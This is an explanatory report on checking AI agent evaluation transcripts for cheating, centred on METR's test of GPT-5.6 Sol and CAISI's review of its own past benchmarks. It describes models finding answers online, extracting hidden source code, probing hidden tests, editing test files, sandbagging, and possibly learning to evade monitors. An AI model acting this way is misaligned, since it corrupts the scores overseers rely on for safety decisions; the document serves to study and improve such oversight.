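# Should published dangerous capability results have to say how transcripts were checked for cheating?

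## How a model can pass a dangerous capability test without having the capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, usually carrying out cyberattacks, helping with biological or chemical weapons, or automating AI research. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether it is safe to release. But a model can sometimes pass in a way the testers didn't intend, such as by finding the answer online, and then the score overstates its abilities. Often the only way to discover this is to read the transcript of the run. This raises the question of whether anyone who publishes such a score should also have to explain how they checked for cheating.

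### How a run works

Cheating is mostly a problem in agent evaluations rather than question-and-answer exams. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can solve complex problems with tools in a feedback loop. The model issues a command, receives the result and chooses its next step, sometimes thousands of times. A model working this way is called an agent, and one attempt at one task is called a run.

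When the run ends, a grader decides whether it passed. The grader may be a program that compares the submitted answer with the correct one, a set of software tests, another language model or a person. Publishers then usually report a pass rate, the share of runs that passed.

Each run also leaves a transcript, which typically holds the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their outputs, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some transcripts also include the model's written reasoning. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the record should also contain the grader's input, rubric and decision, and that judging whether an agent cheated requires the full instructions it received. One AISI exercise with nine models and 71 cyber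 tasks produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

In a common type of cyber test task, the model gets a command line and the address of a server, and must find and submit a secret string, called the flag, stored somewhere on that server. In a run without cheating, the model scans the server, identifies its software, finds a flaw, writes an attack that exploits it and reads the file containing the flag. The grader compares the submitted string with the flag and records a pass.

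Many such tasks come from old hacking competitions, though, and competitors often post their solutions afterwards. A model with internet access can find one of these posts and copy the flag. The grader records the same pass, so the score counts as evidence that the model can break into servers when it only searched the web. CAISI found runs of this kind when it searched its own past tests for cheating. The problem also extends beyond cyber tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent copying a value from its prompt scores as well as one that computed it.

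### Two kinds of cheating

Looking up the flag is an example of what Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination, in which a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer. The model may find the solution on the internet, but testers also sometimes leave it in a configuration file or in the version history of the code the model has to repair. Using this information is improper because a real attacker or programmer would not have it. For example, there is no online walkthrough for a server that nobody has broken into yet. Reading a software manual online is legitimate by the same standard, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* treats it that way.

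Grader gaming means satisfying the grader without doing the task, which is possible because an automatic grader checks a stand-in for what the testers care about. Suppose the model must knock a server offline by exploiting one named flaw, and the grader checks only whether the server still responds. A model that floods the server with junk data until it crashes passes without exploiting the flaw. CAISI's past tests contained cases of this too.

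Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so what matters is whether a success would survive a small change in the setup. A success that came from looking up the flag would not survive, so it shouldn't count just because the agent won. Flooding a server is arguably an attack in its own right and might still work after such a change. That is a reason to report it, but as flooding rather than as evidence of skill at exploiting software flaws.

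Evaluators define cheating differently. Under Hamin and Edelman's definition, a model cheats when it solves a task through a gap between what the testers want to measure and what they built. This definition does not depend on what the model understands; CAISI's *Background* explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut, including when the attempt fails. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, defines it as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

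Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a stricter standard. They confirm a violation only where the transcript gives evidence of a specific mechanism, the model's intent and an effect on the grade. If a pass falls short of that standard but still does not reflect the intended skill, as when a lax grader accepts incomplete work, they call it "unearned". An unearned pass makes the score just as wrong as a violation does, even though the model may not have cheated.

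### Other reasons a score can mislead

A model may pass a test because its developer trained it on data that included the answers, an error that resembles cheating but isn't. CAISI separates this from solution contamination, which happens during the test and can affect a benchmark newer than the model. A web search for an answer leaves a visible tool call in the transcript, while a memorised answer may simply appear in the model's response.

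Refusals, unlike cheating, lower the score. In AISI's exercise, one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Those runs can count as failures even though they are weak evidence of what the model can do. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also lowers scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. A publisher who reports having "reviewed transcripts" may have looked only for refusals or sandbagging, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that anyone checked for cheating.

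Checks for cheating also need to distinguish attempts from successes. A model may try to weaken a test file, for example, but have no effect because the grading system later restores the original. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, uses a scoring rubric that labels cheating "present" if the agent tried it and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the reward. A run that includes an attempt may still end in an honest pass, if the shortcut failed and the model then solved the task properly. Only successful cheating, where the grader counted the result as a pass, inflates a score. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting cases by outcome before anything else. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed runs, it poses little threat to the capability estimate, whatever it suggests about the model's character.

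### Who publishes results, and what depends on them

Developers publish their results mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report its tests and safeguards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Government institutes also publish results. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which they found to trail the leading closed American models. Independent evaluators such as METR publish results as well. Companies increasingly rely on outside testers, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these testers often get limited access and information and little time. These limits make it harder to read thousands of transcripts.

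Test scores matter because a company policy or a law may require safeguards, a delay or a report once a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Most describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and only xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark numbers. So someone usually has to judge whether a score shows that a model has reached the threshold.

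OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations and expert assessments of an upcoming model, Astra, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its policy. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

These policies change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a chapter on Risk Reports that provides for external review. GovAI also describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which is one reason the quality of the underlying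 scores matters outside the companies.

### Checking, describing the check, and publishing the findings

Discussions of transcripts tend to merge three duties. A publisher might have to do an integrity check, meaning a review of transcripts to find passes that a model obtained by cheating. It might have to say how it did the check. Or it might have to publish what the check found, perhaps with the transcripts themselves. CAISI's advice to evaluators covers all three, but in practice a publisher can do one without the others. For example, AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. Readers learn from this that people did a check, but not which runs they read or how much they were likely to miss.

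Requiring publishers to describe how they checked transcripts is the least demanding of the three duties. A publisher that checked nothing could comply by saying so, which would at least warn readers. A description also reveals much less than the transcripts themselves, which can expose private test questions and, in this field, working methods of attack. CAISI suggests that evaluators who cannot share transcripts describe their review method instead.

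*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, aims to let third parties meaningfully assess an evaluation. Applied to cheating, that aim suggests that a description of how transcripts were checked should answer the five questions below. These questions don't come from any law or existing standard. The following sections use them to compare what publishers disclose.

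1. Which runs did the publisher review? CAISI warns that spot-checks may miss infrequent cheating. If one pass in a hundred came from cheating, a reviewer who read twenty passes at random would see none of it about four times in five. A clean result for one model does not carry over to the next, either. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra, though test conditions varied.

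2. Who or what did the reviewing? The reviewer may be a person or a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags suspected cheating, and monitors differ a good deal. The one in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* combines several reviewer models. Each gets a rubric, the transcript and the intended solution, and gives a confidence from 1 to 10; CAISI reported detections that averaged 5 or more. A different cut-off could give a different count, and CAISI found its reviewers more reliable when they knew the intended solution.

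3. What counted as cheating? The definitions above would sort some runs differently, and so can two people using the same one. When two of the paper's authors labelled 39 transcripts for Luo and colleagues, they disagreed in five cases about whether the pass was legitimate, and the same person was always the harsher judge.

4. How often does the check go wrong? The figure to ask for first is the false-negative rate, the share of real cheating that the check misses. Suppose it is 40%: a check that finds three cheated passes then points to about five. With no rate at all, "we found none" is hard to interpret. False alarms matter too, since striking out an honest pass can hide a real capability. Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring a monitor against human labels, on transcripts that played no part in designing its rubric.

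5. What did the check find, and what did the publisher do to the score? The count of successful cheating should stand apart from the count of attempts. The publisher then has to choose whether to mark the cheated runs as failures, leave them as passes or drop them, and a reader needs both the original and the corrected score to see what that choice did. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on it.

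## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, before OpenAI released the model to the public. The evaluation addressed whether Sol could fully automate AI research and development. METR ran the model on a suite of software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon at about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

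### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model would complete in about half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It describes how hard the work is, not how long a model can keep working. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

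METR starts the calculation by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that very long times distort less. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

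The model then attempts each task six times, and METR records every run as a pass or a fail. To relate the passes to the human times, METR fits a curve that is equivalent to this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

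The way an evaluator counts a few long runs can change the result twelvefold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes ten runs each on one-hour, four-hour and 16-hour tasks. The grader passes nine, five and seven of them respectively, but a reviewer finds that the model cheated in six of the seven 16-hour passes. If the evaluator counts those six as failures, the curve crosses 50% at four hours. If it counts them as successes, the curve slopes so gently that it only reaches 50% at about 49 hours, three times the length of the longest task. If it drops them, only four 16-hour runs remain, and the curve crosses 50% at just under five hours. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks honestly, so its results on the long ones determine where its curve crosses 50%.

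Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for Sol, has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, METR (2026) counts only 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for just five of those and uses estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

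### One set of runs, three results

METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest one's 95% interval. This is possible because the intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the luck of individual runs, but not doubt about which passes should count. Kwa and colleagues calculate the intervals by randomly redrawing the tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

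METR describes two examples of Sol's cheating. In one, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with ReAct, one of its standard agent setups. It adds that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

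Each way of scoring the cheated runs assumes something about what would have happened if Sol had not cheated. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed, although a model may cheat on a task that it could have done honestly. Counting them as successes assumes the opposite. Dropping them assumes that they were otherwise much like the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June suggests that they often aren't. It describes agents facing hard tasks that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Dropping such runs therefore probably removes many that would have failed, which raises the estimate. In Sol's case, it also left no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval's upper end was more than five years of full-time work.

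Counting cheating as failure is the easiest approach to defend when measuring what a model has demonstrated. But it is not the cautious choice when assessing whether a model might be dangerous, because it can hide an ability that the model had but did not use.

Some of the uncertainty would have remained even if Sol had never cheated. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the specific number literally, partly because the suite has so few very long tasks. Sol's interval under the standard method was no wider. Sol's cheating made this existing problem much worse because it affected some of the few tasks that could still distinguish strong models.

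According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's public chart of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it did not include Sol. METR has since extended its methods in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). That November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

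### Cheating in METR's other evaluations

Cheating had already changed one of METR's results that spring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking (cheating). After METR corrected for those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

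For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR gives that share as a minimum, for "apparently-successful runs" on long tasks. This is the right way to present it, since reviewers can only count the cheating they detect.

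A rate like this would not be enough to predict how much a score will change. Cheating on a few of the longest tasks can change the score more than cheating the same number of times on tasks the model can do anyway. To judge the effect, a reader needs either the corrected result or a list of the affected tasks and runs.

### Why METR still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's threshold

METR concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR had no robust time horizon estimate for Sol, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art".

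Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the rate of growth than in any one model's time horizon, because a suite with too many easy or hard tasks shifts the estimates for all models together. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could still change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

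METR doesn't say what the trend implied for Sol, but its published figures allow a rough calculation. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Using the current suite, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Four months of growth at those rates would give a time horizon of 23 to 32 hours by late June. That range falls within the interval of 5 to 40 hours and makes 270 hours look implausible.

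However, a trend only predicts what a typical new model can do, and one purpose of testing each new model is to catch the exceptions. To judge whether Sol was an exception, METR had to rely on the benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR doesn't name these benchmarks or say whether anyone checked their transcripts for cheating.

Undetected cheating in those scores would do little to weaken METR's conclusion. Cheating inflates a score, so if Sol's scores looked ordinary even with some cheating in them, its real abilities were probably no higher. Refusals, sandbagging or a poor test setup would be more worrying, because they can make Sol look less capable than it is. Another concern is that OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, supplied the scores, and METR does not report how OpenAI selected them.

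The better reasons to accept the conclusion have little to do with Sol's time horizon. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so even a very long horizon would not show that a model could run a research programme. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents were much weaker at challenges requiring strategic judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. That result is hard to reconcile with research having been fully automated five months earlier.

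METR was therefore probably right about Sol, but mainly because full automation is such a high bar. Evidence this rough would give little support to a claim that a model was just below a threshold.

### How METR checked for cheating

In its June post, METR gives its fullest answer on what counted as cheating, with a definition and examples. It says it marks cheating "attempts" as failures, but doesn't explain how it scores a run in which a shortcut fails and the model then solves the task honestly. If it marks those runs as failures too, it is rejecting legitimate passes, and the 11.3-hour estimate is too low.

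METR also reports how the check affected the score. Its three estimates are unusually informative because they show that the result depends on how METR treats the cheating. But METR doesn't give the number of cheated runs or the cheating rate, saying only that the rate was the highest for any public model tested in the same setup. Its two examples fall well short of what OpenAI had recommended a month earlier, which was that readers be able to see which apparent successes evaluators disqualified and why.

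METR's general page on time horizons describes how it reviews runs. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR flags possible cheating using language models, keyword searches and manual review. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. METR presumably followed this procedure for Sol, but the June post does not mention it.

Even on the general page, METR doesn't specify whether the automated search covers every run, how many unflagged transcripts people read, or which language models do the flagging. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting. This can make cheating easier to recognise, but METR doesn't report whether its reviewers used it for that purpose.

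The biggest gap is that METR publishes no error rate for its check on either page. Its procedure is better suited to catching false alarms than misses, because human reviewers can clear an honest run that the software flagged, but a cheated pass that nobody flags stays in the score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February mentions improvements to the automated monitors that catch cheating, but it gives no error rate either. METR has the skills to measure one. The same report describes an experiment on how accurately a monitor detected agents pursuing an extra task alongside their assigned one, and METR has also built MALT, a dataset of labelled transcripts that researchers can use to test monitors.

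Without an error rate, it will be hard to tell whether future models cheat less or hide it better. METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. But METR warned that if future models show far less of this behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* treats the openness as less reassuring. It cites tests by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, in which Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so.

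### OpenAI's right to review the post

METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was meant to protect confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone. Still, METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

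METR attached the same note about these terms to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. METR also depends on OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for model access and for tokens, the units of usage that companies normally charge for.

METR later obtained different terms from Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

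Under the June terms, OpenAI might have had grounds to treat Sol's cheating rate as confidential, because METR measured it on an unreleased model. That argument hardly applies to a description of METR's own monitors and reviewers. METR could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on public information, and its general page already described much of the procedure. It could have linked to that page and added the procedure's error rate, or said it had not measured one, without revealing anything about Sol.

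## CAISI's search of its own past tests for cheating

CAISI tests AI models for the US government and relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through transcripts of its own earlier tests for passes that models had obtained by cheating. It had collected these runs for other purposes, and some may have contributed to scores it had already published. The office has since changed its name, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.

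### How CAISI searched

CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it built a monitor from three reviewer models. For each benchmark, CAISI wrote a rubric listing the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category for anything new. The reviewers also marked whether the cheating had led directly to a pass, to distinguish successful cheating from attempts.

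Early versions of the monitor were deliberately oversensitive. The reviewer models might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. Where the reviewer models disagreed, CAISI looked for unclear rules and rewrote them. People also confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

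Starting with an oversensitive monitor reduces the risk of missed cases, which human reviewers cannot correct afterwards. However, CAISI does not report how many cases the finished monitor missed. It warns that false negatives are possible, and Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* presents the rates of successful cheating as lower bounds.

### What CAISI found

The results cover three benchmarks. Cybench contains challenges from old hacking competitions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix real past bugs in open-source software, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. In CVE-Bench, the model must attack a server through one publicly known vulnerability, and the grader checks the server for a particular effect, such as a crash.

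| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating | Share of all runs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | GPT-5 three times and o3 once, by finding solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3 twice, by looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o4-mini five times, with changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | 15 | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, by causing the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

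Newer models have replaced all of these, so the counts are not a guide to how often current models cheat. CAISI cited research from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic suggesting that the problem would grow. The researchers built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated on them more.

The counts also depend on what CAISI classed as cheating. Opus 4 looked at later changes to the code in some SWE-bench runs, but CAISI never found it reading the fix for the bug it was working on, so those runs are not in the table. Agents also found a Cybench flag that was in a configuration file by accident. CAISI doesn't report how many passes came from that leak.

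The percentages combine all the models, which makes the cheating look more evenly spread than it was. CAISI ran five models once each on the 498 SWE-bench tasks, or 2,490 runs in total. The five cases from o4-mini are 0.2% of that total but 1% of o4-mini's own runs. The percentages also include failed runs in the denominator. If models passed half of their CVE-Bench runs, cheating in 4.8% of all runs would account for almost 10% of the passes.

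### How much the cheating could change a score

Suppose o4-mini had passed 250 of the 498 SWE-bench tasks. Reclassifying five passes as failures would lower its score from 50.2% to 49.2%, which is less than the ordinary uncertainty in these scores. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports standard errors mostly around two percentage points on this benchmark.

On a 15-task benchmark with one attempt per task, reclassifying one pass as a failure would lower the score by almost seven percentage points, and reclassifying five would lower it by 33. CAISI ran some models on CVE-Bench several times, so each run had less effect on the score. But repetition doesn't help much if the task has a loophole, because the model may exploit it on every attempt. Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks.

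How evaluators treat cheated runs also matters more on a small benchmark. CAISI suggests that they might discard these runs when they are rare, or have the scoring system mark them as failures when they are common. If a model passes 10 of 15 tasks but cheats on three of those 10, counting the three as failures gives a score of 47%, while discarding them gives 58%.

### Attempts were much more common than successes

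CAISI found that models often tried to cheat without gaining anything. On Cybench, all 14 listed models tried to guess the flag from clues in the task description at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's source code to weaken it, which had no effect on the real server. On SWE-bench, o4-mini edited the test files in eight cases, also without effect.

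These attempts did not raise any scores. The edits to the SWE-bench tests failed because the grader restores the original files before scoring, but the same behaviour could have produced false passes on a benchmark without that protection.

### Changes to internet access and task rules

CAISI responded partly by restricting internet access. It decided to run coding tests fully offline, but to let models install software packages and visit approved websites in cyber tests. It had seen models use the internet legitimately in those tests, for example to look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography challenges. Blocking all access would prevent some cheating, but it could also make a model look less capable than it would be in a real attack. Leaving access open can also affect scores substantially. CAISI cites work by Scale AI, another evaluator, which caught models looking up benchmark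 answers. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

CAISI also found problems in its own instructions. It had never told models not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it hadn't told them they had to use the specified vulnerability. It had also banned them from looking up additional vulnerability details there, in wording so broad that it seemed to rule out downloading the target's source code, which CAISI considered a normal part of the work.

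This made rule-breaking a poor guide to cheating. A model that copied a Cybench flag from a website had broken no stated rule, but its pass was not evidence of hacking skill. A model that downloaded source code on CVE-Bench might have broken a rule while demonstrating the skill CAISI wanted to measure. CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to test, so only the first model cheated.

The new CVE-Bench instructions allow models to download and inspect source code, but not to search for exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. They state that crashing the server by some other route counts as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced the monitor's false alarms.

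### CAISI's advice on disclosure

CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or at least a representative subset, so that others can look for problems. If secrecy or a private benchmark prevents this, it suggests they publish the test configuration and explain how they reviewed transcripts for cheating.

Published transcripts have already helped in both ways. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts transcripts from the models it ranks. After users discovered that some models could read future fixes in the code's version history, they could use these transcripts to assess the effect on the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs had access. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified whether to allow it.

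None of this is binding. In its conclusion, NIST (2025) uses the words "we encourage" to ask other evaluators to look for cheating and share their findings. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI later contributed its lessons to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators.

### Does CAISI follow its own advice?

CAISI answers several of the five disclosure questions in its write-up. It explains how the monitor and the human reviewers worked, what counted as cheating and how many successful cases they found. It doesn't give an error rate, the exact number of transcripts searched or any corrected scores. It doesn't say whether the cheated runs had contributed to scores it had already published.

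The three cheated passes may have counted toward a published score. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the Cybench scores as 74% for GPT-5 and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. On 12 December, shortly after writing up its search for cheating, CAISI published an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. That evaluation gives 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for DeepSeek V3.1, so GPT-5's score seems not to have changed. Either the score never included the cheated passes, or CAISI had already removed them, or it still included them.

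Removing three passes would hardly matter here. GPT-5's score of 73.5% on 40 tasks fits 147 passes in 200 runs, or five attempts per task. With three fewer passes, it would have scored 72%, still far ahead of DeepSeek. The CVE-Bench ranking in the same table would be easier to change. Opus 4 leads GPT-5 by 66.7% to 65.6%, and CAISI names Opus 4, but not GPT-5, among the models that had bypassed the intended vulnerability. If Opus 4 had six or fewer attempts per task, reclassifying one of its passes as a failure would eliminate the lead.

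CAISI says nothing about checking for cheating in the Kimi K2 evaluation, and refers readers to the September report for its methods. That report came out two months before the write-up, so at best it describes an earlier procedure. Three evaluations from 2026 provide a better test of whether CAISI follows its advice:

- In May, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It describes the agent setup, the limits on how much text the model could process and how it checked for configuration errors.
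- In July, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An appendix covers everything from the graphics chips to which safeguards were active.
- Later that month came UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes the number of tasks, the number of attempts at a simulated network attack and the token limit.

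CAISI follows its own advice on configurations fairly well, although it leaves out what internet access the models had. It does not follow its advice on transcript review. In the three evaluations, it answers none of the five disclosure questions, and it does not share the transcripts. CAISI may well have checked the runs, but readers cannot tell. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, since CAISI had already published a description of its monitor and could have referred to it in a sentence.

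CAISI had warned that models with internet access may find past solutions to tasks like the ones in these evaluations. CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, consists of 285 challenges from a hacking education platform. ExploitBench, which it used to test GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

The cyber chart in the GLM-5.2 assessment still includes older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, and CAISI does not say whether it corrected them. To compare models that took different tests, CAISI fits a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on an AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Any cheated pass left in the data makes the cheating model look more able and the task look easier. Passing the task then counts for less, which slightly lowers the ability estimates for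 models that attempted it without cheating.

### How unchecked cheating could affect CAISI's conclusions

CAISI mostly uses these scores to compare Chinese and American models, so cheating by either country's models could distort the result. On Cybench, CAISI found successful cheating only by OpenAI models. If that pattern continued, unchecked scores would exaggerate the American lead. The government has an interest in that lead. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the September results as clear evidence that "American AI dominates".

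The largest gaps would probably survive a check for cheating. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. If none of DeepSeek's passes came from cheating, more than half of GPT-5.5's would have to for the gap to close. That rate is far above anything in CAISI's write-up, though the rate Luo and colleagues found for Claude Fable 5 means it is not impossible. Cheating could more easily explain the gap between GLM-5.2, at 39%, and Claude Opus 4.8, at 48%, because it would only have to account for about a fifth of Opus 4.8's passes.

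Transcript checks matter most when a conclusion depends on very few runs. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI took this to indicate that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access. On average it reached only step 17, so the claim depends heavily on that one run. If K3 had used a shortcut that only existed in the simulation, the evidence would be much weaker. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for its published capability evaluations, which suggests that someone read the transcript of that run, but the joint assessment doesn't mention a review.

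UK AISI and CAISI also give GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, two weeks earlier. The difference could come from new runs, a different setup or a change in scoring. Readers cannot tell whether anyone reclassified a run, though a fuller account of the methods might have explained the difference.

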